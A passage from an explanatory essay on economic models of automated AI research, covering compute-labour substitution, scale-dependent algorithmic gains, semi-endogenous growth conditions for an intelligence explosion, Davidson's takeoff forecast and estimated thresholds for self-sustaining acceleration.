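Those shares assume an elasticity of 1, which Besiroglu and colleagues report is consistent with their data. By the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, salaries are now only about a third of the cost of training models, so compute's share seems to have grown since then. That share would grow if compute became cheaper and could replace labour, but it would also grow if language models simply need more compute than image recognition did. The 2.58 figure has the same problem.

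More recently, OpenAI reported a 100-fold rise in the share of its research compute used by coding agents. Those chips could have run experiments, so OpenAI evidently judged the agents' work to be worth more than some of those experiments. In the constant-elasticity model, when an input becomes cheaper, companies spend a larger share of their budget on it only if the elasticity is above 1. Agents make research labour cheaper, so the shift looks like evidence of substitution.

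But the relevant share is the one for all research labour, including salaries. If OpenAI is running agents instead of hiring people, that share may not have risen. Part of the growth also came from agents becoming good enough to use, which could happen at any elasticity. Agents also write the code for experiments, so more coding may increase demand for experimental compute.

Companies that are behind the leaders can sometimes replace experiments with other people's results, but a company at the frontier has nobody to copy from, however many researchers it employs. Denain and Wu therefore expected companies that are behind to spend a larger share of their compute on final training runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai doesn't fit, as its share is close to OpenAI's.

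### Gains that appear only at large scale

Small experiments can replace large ones only if they pick out the ideas that work at full scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how the benefit of past discoveries depends on scale. It expresses each benefit as a saving in compute, so a tenfold gain means the new method matches the old one with a tenth of the compute. An earlier study estimated that algorithms for language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

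Gundlach and colleagues first removed individual improvements from a small modern model and retrained it. Most of these improvements had given less than a twofold gain. They then went back to an LSTM, the main type of language model before 2017, and found that the improvements together had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. This makes it harder for a laboratory to rely on many small, separate tests, because it must also test the improvements in combination to learn their total effect.

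They then trained both LSTMs and Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, at a range of sizes. If the part of a model's error that training can remove falls as $C^{-\alpha}$ for the old design and as $C^{-\beta}$ for the new one, with $\beta$ larger than $\alpha$, the compute saving is

$$f(C)\propto C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

The saving grows with scale. It was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a better one. The paper's figures imply that it roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. Extrapolated to $1.3\times10^{22}$ operations, the training budget for 2023 on the trend among notable models, the total gain comes to about 3,360-fold:

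| Source of the gain | Factor at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 |

The gains in the top two rows depend on scale and make up 88% of the total, measured logarithmically. At small scale, all the improvements together give a gain of less than 100-fold, including rough allowances for better data and other factors the experiments left out.

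Someone limited to small experiments would still have chosen the Transformer, which was already several times better at that scale, but would have underestimated it. The balance between model size and data is a better example of small experiments misleading people. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI derived a rule for that balance from fairly small models, and it recommended too little data for large ones. Following the rule did almost no harm within the range they had tested, so the mistake became serious only later, with larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected it in 2022. Later work traced the error partly to the small size of the models, but also to a miscount of their parameters and a poor choice of training settings. More careful researchers could have avoided those last two mistakes without more chips.

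The calculation extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The largest model tested had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 training budgets are around 100,000 times larger than those in the experiments. Few people have studied how to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, which has since become a large part of training.

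If the pattern holds, a chip shortage makes it harder for laboratories to recognise the best algorithmic ideas and reduces what they gain from the ideas they already have. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, capabilities stop improving once compute stops growing, however many researchers are at work.

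They also argue that the past may be a poor guide, because companies had fast-growing compute and so looked for methods that made good use of it. With a fixed number of chips, companies would have good reason to look for methods that work well at that size, as university laboratories already do. Automated researchers might find many such methods, because so few people with large budgets have looked for them. Gundlach and colleagues show that the best-known discoveries favoured scale, but they can't show how many discoveries that don't favour scale remain to be made.

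### Varying the compute on purpose

A company could learn more from an experiment on its own researchers than from another decade of spending data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, so that neither market trends nor a manager's faith in a project could distort the comparison. They concede that this is expensive and list two cheaper versions. One uses AI agents in place of human researchers. In the other, the company just asks managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

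The survey would probably reveal little, because no manager can judge progress finely enough to tell the possible elasticities of substitution apart. If labour and compute start with equal weight, doubling only the number of researchers raises research effort 1.33-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, 1.41-fold at 1 and 1.46-fold at 2. Larger changes produce much clearer differences, and taking compute away costs less than hiring. A team with a tenth of its usual compute would keep 18% of its output at an elasticity of 0.5, 32% at 1 and 43% at 2.

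The company would also have to test each team's best methods at nearly full scale, which would account for most of the cost. If the teams with little compute find almost as many improvements as the others, and these also work in a large model, then a laboratory with plenty of automated researchers could keep making progress through a chip shortage. If their improvements look just as good in small models but fail in the large one, the near-frontier version of the economic model is closer to the truth, and the supply of chips will limit research. If they find few improvements of any kind, then even small-scale research needs more compute than they had.

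A trial lasting a few months could still make compute look more important than it is, because researchers who are used to having plenty need time to learn other ways of working. Contact between teams could bias the result the other way, since those with little compute could borrow results from others in the company.

Two tests from 2026 varied how much AI agents could spend. In TasteVal, agents seemed to use experimental compute more efficiently when they spent more on reasoning, though with wide uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues report less encouraging results from a METR test in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars per run. By comparison, human contributors' labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% increase in training speed.

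The METR curve comes from a single run, and it doesn't measure how well thinking and experiments can replace each other, because the agents' spending covered both. But NanoGPT experiments are small, and more money could have bought more of them, so the agents seem to have run out of good ideas before they ran out of compute. If the same is true of larger projects, giving today's agents more chips would help less than making them better researchers.

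## Growth models of research inputs

Human researchers, too, usually find each improvement harder than the last, because they make the easier ones first. AI progress therefore speeds up only if research input grows fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty. Economists study this with *semi-endogenous growth models*, in which progress comes from research but each advance makes the next harder to find.

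### From research to progress

Let $A$ be the quality of AI algorithms, on a scale where doubling $A$ halves the compute needed for the same result. Whitfill and Wu use the equation

$$\dot A=\theta\,A^{\phi}\,Y^{\lambda}$$

where $\dot A$ is the improvement per year and $Y$ is research effort, which combines experimental compute and research labour through the elasticity formula given earlier. The other symbols are parameters:

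- $\theta$ converts research effort into progress.
- $\phi$ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If it is below 1, a constant research effort produces smaller and smaller percentage gains. If it is above 1, the percentage gains grow even when nobody adds any effort.
- $\lambda$, which is at most 1, is the penalty for working in parallel. At 1, doubling research effort doubles progress. At 0.5, doubling it gives only 1.4 times the progress, because people duplicate each other's work.

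The parallel penalty may differ between humans and automated researchers. It should hardly apply to a tool that makes every researcher twice as fast, because the tool doesn't add people who might duplicate each other's work. The penalty is harder to predict for ten thousand copies of one model, which may all have the same idea but can also share results instantly.

It is difficult to measure $\phi$ and $\lambda$ separately, but their combined effect shows up in the historical record. If research effort and algorithms both grow at steady rates, $g_Y$ and $g_A$, the equation requires

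$$g_A=r\,g_Y,\qquad r=\frac{\lambda}{1-\phi}$$

$r$ is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists published estimates, including 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. The range for language models is 1.07 to 3.21.

### Explosive growth with a fixed number of chips

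Once software can replace human researchers, better algorithms (a higher $A$) also increase the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. In the growth model, doubling $A$ doubles this number. This assumes that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to run an AI system by as much as they reduce the compute needed to train it.

Whitfill and Wu work out when this feedback makes algorithms improve at an ever faster rate while the numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed:

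| Compute and labour are | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Complements ($\sigma<1$) | $\phi>1$ |
| Neutral ($\sigma=1$) | $\phi+(1-a)\lambda>1$ |
| Substitutes ($\sigma>1$) | $\phi+\lambda>1$ |

If compute and labour are complements, research effort has a ceiling. Growth can then keep speeding up only if discoveries make later discoveries so much easier that a fixed team of humans would also have caused an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

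In the neutral case there is no ceiling, but additional copies increase only the labour part of research effort, which has weight $1-a$. If the inputs are substitutes, copies can take over nearly all the work, and research effort eventually grows in proportion to $A$. The condition is then $r>1$, which means that each doubling of algorithms has to supply more than enough additional research for the next.

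Suppose $\phi$ is 0.5, $\lambda$ is 0.6, and compute and labour have equal weight. If compute and labour are substitutes, the sum is 1.1, which is just enough for explosive growth. In the neutral case the sum is 0.8, which is too low, and if they are complements it falls well short. Ideas are equally hard to find in all three cases, which differ only in the role of compute.

Explosive growth can still be slow for a long time. If the first doubling of algorithms takes a year, later doublings take this long:

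| Sum in the condition | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.5 years | 20 years |
| 1.0 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.1 | 6 months | 7.5 years |
| 1.5 | 16 days | 3.3 years |

With a sum of 1.1, the first ten doublings take 7.5 years, only a quarter less time than at steady growth. A chip supply growing 2.5-fold a year would grow more than 900-fold in that time, so the number of chips could not be treated as fixed. The fixed-chip conditions are therefore most informative about explosions that finish within a year or two.

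### Growth when the chip supply also grows

A growing chip supply affects algorithms even when $r$ is below 1 and no explosion is possible. Suppose chips for experiments and for running automated researchers both grow at the rate $g_K$. If compute and labour are complements, chips set the pace and research effort grows at $g_K$ in the long run. If they are substitutes, it grows at $g_K+g_A$, because the number of copies rises with both chips and algorithms. Putting these rates into $g_A=r\,g_Y$ gives

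$$g_A=r\,g_K\ \text{ for complements},\qquad g_A=\frac{r}{1-r}\,g_K\ \text{ for substitutes}$$

With $r=0.8$, close to the chess estimate, the long-run growth of algorithms is:

| | Chips grow 2.5-fold a year | Chips grow 1.37-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Complements | 2.1-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Neutral, equal weights | 3.4-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Substitutes | 39-fold | 3.5-fold |

The first column uses the growth in new AI compute since 2024. The second uses the rate at which purchases could still grow after AI spending reached its maximum share of GDP. In every row, slower growth in chip supply means slower progress in algorithms. The rates take years to settle, and algorithms may reach a natural limit before they can improve 39-fold a year for very long. But the comparison shows that substitution makes chip growth more valuable, because every additional chip runs AI researchers who make all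 the other chips more productive.

### Davidson's forecast of 2023

Tom Davidson used equations like these in *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*, a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The report estimates how long it would take to go from AI that could automate a fifth of all cognitive tasks, by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson's best guess was that this would require 10,000 times as much *effective compute*, which is physical compute multiplied by the quality of algorithms. The median time in his simulations was about three years.

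In the model, investment accelerates when investors and governments "wake up" to AI's potential, at the point where AI could automate about 6% of cognitive tasks. From then on:

- world spending on compute doubles about every three years;
- the people and equipment in hardware research grow by 17% a year, up from 4%;
- the labour in software research grows by 25% a year, up from 20%.

Davidson based the first figure on the growth of semiconductor revenue, the time it takes to build a chip plant, and the expansion of munitions production in wartime. The largest training run could grow faster for a while, because one developer could triple its share of the world's chips each year until it reached a cap.

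Better hardware arrives slowly in this model, because the computing that a dollar buys depends on *cumulative* research spending. Davidson's fit to past data gives about five doublings of computing per dollar for each doubling of that total. If research spending is 1 a year and has been growing by 5% a year, the total so far is 20. Now let the growth of yearly spending jump to 17%:

| Years after the jump | Yearly spending | Total so far | Growth of the total | Computing per dollar doubles every |
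|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 20 | 5% | 2.8 years |
| 4 | 2.0 | 26 | 8% | 1.8 years |
| 8 | 3.9 | 37 | 11% | 1.3 years |
| 16 | 15 | 103 | 15% | 0.9 years |

The growth rate of cumulative research spending is the year's spending divided by the total so far, so after decades of research, each new year adds proportionally little. An overnight doubling of yearly spending would immediately raise that rate from 5% to 10%. Davidson thought such a jump plausible but doubted that the industry could use so much new money productively.

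Automated researchers could produce a far bigger jump. The model reserves a fixed share of research tasks for equipment, which neither people nor AI can replace. Davidson's "wild guess" is that with unlimited AI labour and no additional equipment, hardware research could speed up about 100-fold and GDP could rise about sixfold. In the example above, research at 100 times the original rate would match everything done so far in about ten weeks. But the 100-fold limit applies only to inventing better chips. Chipmakers would still have to upgrade or build plants to make them, and Davidson's model includes a delay for this.

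The model is more optimistic about the rest of the economy. It assumes that companies use AI as soon as it can do a task and that displaced workers move to other tasks immediately. Critics object that large-scale automation needs new supply chains, for instance for robots, and that parts previously needed only in small numbers would become scarce. Each shortage might be temporary, but a series of them could take years to clear. To allow for some frictions, Davidson made his own estimates of the transition about 30% longer than the simulated ones. Increasing the parallel penalty by lowering $\lambda$ from 0.7 to 0.1, an extreme change, also delays full automation by about five years in the public version of the model.

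Growth since 2023 has been much faster than Davidson assumed. His assumed doubling every three years is equivalent to 26% growth a year, but Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the worldwide value of AI computing grew by 166% in 2025, and four large companies planned to raise their capital spending by 77% in 2026. The number of staff at the leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year, while he assumed 25% annual growth for software labour.

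These comparisons exaggerate his error because the definitions differ. Davidson estimated spending on all compute, whereas AI chip production has grown partly by taking memory and packaging capacity from other products. He defines software labour as research work adjusted for quality, while company headcounts include sales staff and people hired from rivals. These figures don't allow a comparison for hardware research, since higher chip sales don't show how much chip makers spend on research.

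Investors also recognised AI's economic potential earlier than the model predicted. Davidson valued the automation of 20% of cognitive tasks at about $10 trillion a year, so automating 6% would be worth about $3 trillion. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that worldwide sales of AI software and services were around $72 billion in 2025, although AI could probably already do more than companies were using it for. Davidson's three-year doubling time may still prove realistic once AI uses most of the chip industry's output and can grow only as fast as the industry.

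### When AI pays for its own chips

In other models, AI's earnings determine how many chips people buy. In Epoch AI's GATE, which Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues published in 2025, investors choose how to divide the economy's output between consumption, compute and other capital. More compute produces better AI, which automates more tasks and raises output, and part of the additional output buys more compute. Very rapid expansion costs extra in the model, which roughly accounts for lead times.

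The strength of this feedback depends on how badly the remaining human tasks hold back the rest. If AI takes over a share $\alpha$ of tasks and becomes unlimited in supply, output can rise at most by the factor

$$(1-\alpha)^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

where $\sigma$ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that GATE sets it at 0.61, with 0.83 at the top of its range. Automating half of all tasks could then raise output at most 6-fold at 0.61 and 59-fold at 0.83. Davidson's assumption is equivalent to an elasticity of two thirds, which gives 8-fold. A small difference in a number that nobody has measured well therefore makes a large difference to how many chips the economy could afford.

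*When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research, has a general method for economies with several feedbacks. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI, with three main loops:

- Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms.
- More capable AI raises output, which pays for more training compute and data, which make AI more capable.
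- More capable AI raises output, which pays for more automated researchers and experiments, which improve algorithms and so make AI more capable.

The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity when the previous one rises by 1%. Loops that pass through algorithms also need an adjustment for the rising difficulty of research. If the strengths add up to more than 1, progress accelerates. Suppose three loops have strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. None is strong enough to accelerate progress alone, but together they reach 1.1. A researcher who held chips fixed would measure only the 0.6 and conclude that progress would slow down.

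The general condition is that the largest eigenvalue of a matrix must be above 1. The matrix is similar to the one that determines the von Neumann growth rate, but its entries measure how strongly having more of one input speeds up the accumulation of another.

This condition shows whether growth would accelerate, but not how soon. It assumes that 1% more output leads to 1% more investment in chips, with no delay while new plants are built. Cunningham and colleagues themselves expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the research loop.

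The loop also works differently for a company than for a country. An AI company with more capable models already earns more and attracts more investment, so it can buy more chips. Once AI spending approaches its maximum share of GDP, GDP has to grow faster for this to continue. There is little sign of faster growth yet. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the past three years. AI could also become very good at improving algorithms without becoming much more useful elsewhere, in which case research would speed up but customers would have little reason to pay for the additional chips.

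### More copies and more kinds of work

The models so far treat research labour as one quantity, so enough copies of a weak AI system can replace an excellent researcher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* drops this assumption by dividing research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is the amount of work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. With a fixed stock of chips, an intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do limit progress. If only capability improves, the same compute has to cover more tasks without any additional workers.

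The paper estimates the return on each kind of progress, and both returns must be above 1. The return on efficiency is simply the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research labour. In continuous yearly rates, it comes to

$$\frac{0.92}{0.86}\approx1.07$$

A rate of 0.92 corresponds to about 2.5-fold a year.

The capability estimate starts from METR's time horizon, the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that a model completes with 50% success. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled every 131 days. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, the paper estimates that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that still needed people. It attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to better software and the rest to more compute, and counts only the software share. The resulting return is 3.45, well above the threshold.

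Because these inputs are uncertain, the paper draws them at random 200,000 times from plausible ranges. Both returns are above 1 in 49% of the draws. According to the paper, this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect the spread of published evidence. Efficiency is the weaker of the two returns in 80% of draws. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

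The capability estimate looks too optimistic. At 131 days per doubling, after one year people would be needed for only 8% of the work that needed them at the start. Nothing like that has happened at Anthropic, where Claude did none of the AI research and development with full autonomy in August 2026. METR's tasks are self-contained and easier to score than most research, and a model that succeeds half the time still needs someone to check its work.

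The 49% figure also applies only if experiments don't limit research, because the model leaves out experimental compute. Growing chip supplies, however, would make the efficiency condition easier to meet. If chips for automated researchers and efficiency each grow 2.5-fold a year, the automated workforce grows more than sixfold a year, with hardware and efficiency contributing equally.

### What slower compute growth would do

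In *Forecasting AI time horizon under compute slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that compute drives progress in two ways, by training larger models and by supporting the research that improves algorithms. Their model rules out an explosion driven by software alone. Compute and the time horizon both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which in their model implies that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. Using OpenAI's projections of its compute, they find that AI would reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests.

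Suppose the growth of training compute slows from 4.5-fold to 2-fold a year. Starting from a horizon that doubles every 131 days, the two views of algorithms give these results:

| How algorithms respond | Horizon doubles every |
|---|---|
| Compute growth doesn't slow | 131 days |
| Algorithms keep improving at the old rate | 185 days |
| Algorithms slow down in proportion to compute | 284 days |

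The second row uses the 46% share for software, and the third follows from proportional growth. The difference between them is the part of the slowdown caused by having less compute for research.

Proportional growth is hard to test because compute growth has never slowed for long during the period the data cover. Two quantities that both grow steadily will look proportional whether or not one causes the other. Automated researchers could also break the relationship by doing more with each experiment, which past data from human researchers can't show.

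### How much research one index point has to buy

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether AI progress is already feeding on itself. They looked for *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning progress that speeds up even though human labour, chips and other outside inputs stay fixed. They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Their condition is

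$$r\times u\times s>1$$

where:

- $r$ is the return to research, as above. They take algorithms and research inputs to have both grown threefold a year, so $r=\ln3/\ln3=1$.
- $u$ is the proportional increase in research effort that comes with one more index point.
- $s$ is the number of index points that come with each unit increase in the natural logarithm of effective compute. Epoch AI's data give about 6.5, so ten times the compute adds about 15 points.

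The threshold for $u$ is therefore $1/6.5$, or about 15%. With training compute fixed, algorithms have to improve by roughly 15% to raise the index by one point. At a return of 1, research effort has to grow by 15% with every point to keep progress at the same pace. If a one-point gain raises research effort by more than that, the next point arrives sooner. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet the threshold it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

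To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Anthropic's coding agent in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread evenly over the 16 points, this gives

$$u=\frac{\ln4}{16}\approx0.087$$

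or about 9% per point, well short of 15%.

The fourfold gain is self-reported and probably too high. It comes from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points come from a different model's score. Research effort also rises by less than labour does. If labour has a weight of one third and the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1, quadrupling labour raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.

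METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's progress would give 4% per point over 16 points, or 8% per point over 8 points. But the pace of progress isn't quite the same as research effort.

However, 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful for research. If nearly all of the fourfold gain came during the last eight points, the recent figure would be 17%, which is above the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the return to keep rising, so an average below the threshold doesn't rule out acceleration soon.

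Another way to estimate $u$ is from spending. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the share of research spending that goes to inference by a number that compares better AI with more AI. Older studies suggest that one index point is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more copies. Even at the upper end, inference would have to account for just over half of all research spending to reach the threshold. Its share was probably far below that when the calibration data were collected, but it has been growing quickly.

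### A different estimate of algorithmic progress

The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve, and estimates disagree. The threefold figure covers only *pretraining*, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. A 2026 estimate by Epoch AI's Anson Ho, which Cunningham and colleagues list but don't use in their calculation, puts progress across all stages at tenfold a year. If research inputs still triple, the return rises to $\ln10/\ln3\approx2.1$ and the threshold falls to

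$$u>\frac{1}{2.1\times6.5}\approx0.07$$

The 9% is now above the threshold instead of below it. With inputs tripling each year, the verdict changes once algorithms improve more than about sevenfold a year. The table shows the threshold for other combinations:

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Inputs grow 2-fold | Inputs grow 3-fold | Inputs grow 5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 12% | 18% | 27% |
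| 3-fold | 10% | 15% | 23% |
| 3.5-fold | 9% | 13% | 20% |
| 10-fold | 5% | 7% | 11% |

The tenfold figure doesn't prove that acceleration has begun, because the other numbers in the calculation probably have to change too. Research inputs may have grown faster in the years when algorithms improved faster, as OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute going to coding agents suggests. If total inputs grew fivefold a year, the threshold would be 11%.

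The slope of 6.5 doesn't fit well with the tenfold figure either. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, the index should have risen by about 17 points a year with threefold annual progress in algorithms, or about 25 with tenfold progress. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 are only 16 points apart, though they were released more than a year apart. A rise of 16 points a year with tenfold progress would imply a slope of 4.2, which would raise the threshold back to 11%. Training compute may have grown more slowly than 4.5-fold recently, which would lower the threshold again, but few training compute figures are public for models released since 2024.

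The true threshold would be higher if progress in algorithms depends partly on growing compute, as Gundlach and colleagues found. But the main calibration also leaves out a feedback loop that works in the other direction. It includes better ways to train models but not more efficient ways to run them, which would let the same chips run more automated researchers. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop in an appendix and show that it could start an acceleration even if the main loop is too weak. Based on METR's NanoGPT test, they think it is weak at present.

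An acceleration of AI research could also stop after some months, because some efficiency gains are limited. If two steps each use half of the compute and AI speeds up only one of them, the total saving can't exceed half. Software that already uses a chip at 50% of its full speed can at most double its efficiency.

Two of the economists behind the calibration describe it in the METR note as a very loose first draft, and they don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. AI companies have some of the missing figures, including how much compute they used to train models released since 2024 and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and inference. Publishing those figures would narrow the range of thresholds considerably. Measuring the effect of one index point on research is harder, because it would take controlled trials in which some teams get the newer model and others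 keep the old one.
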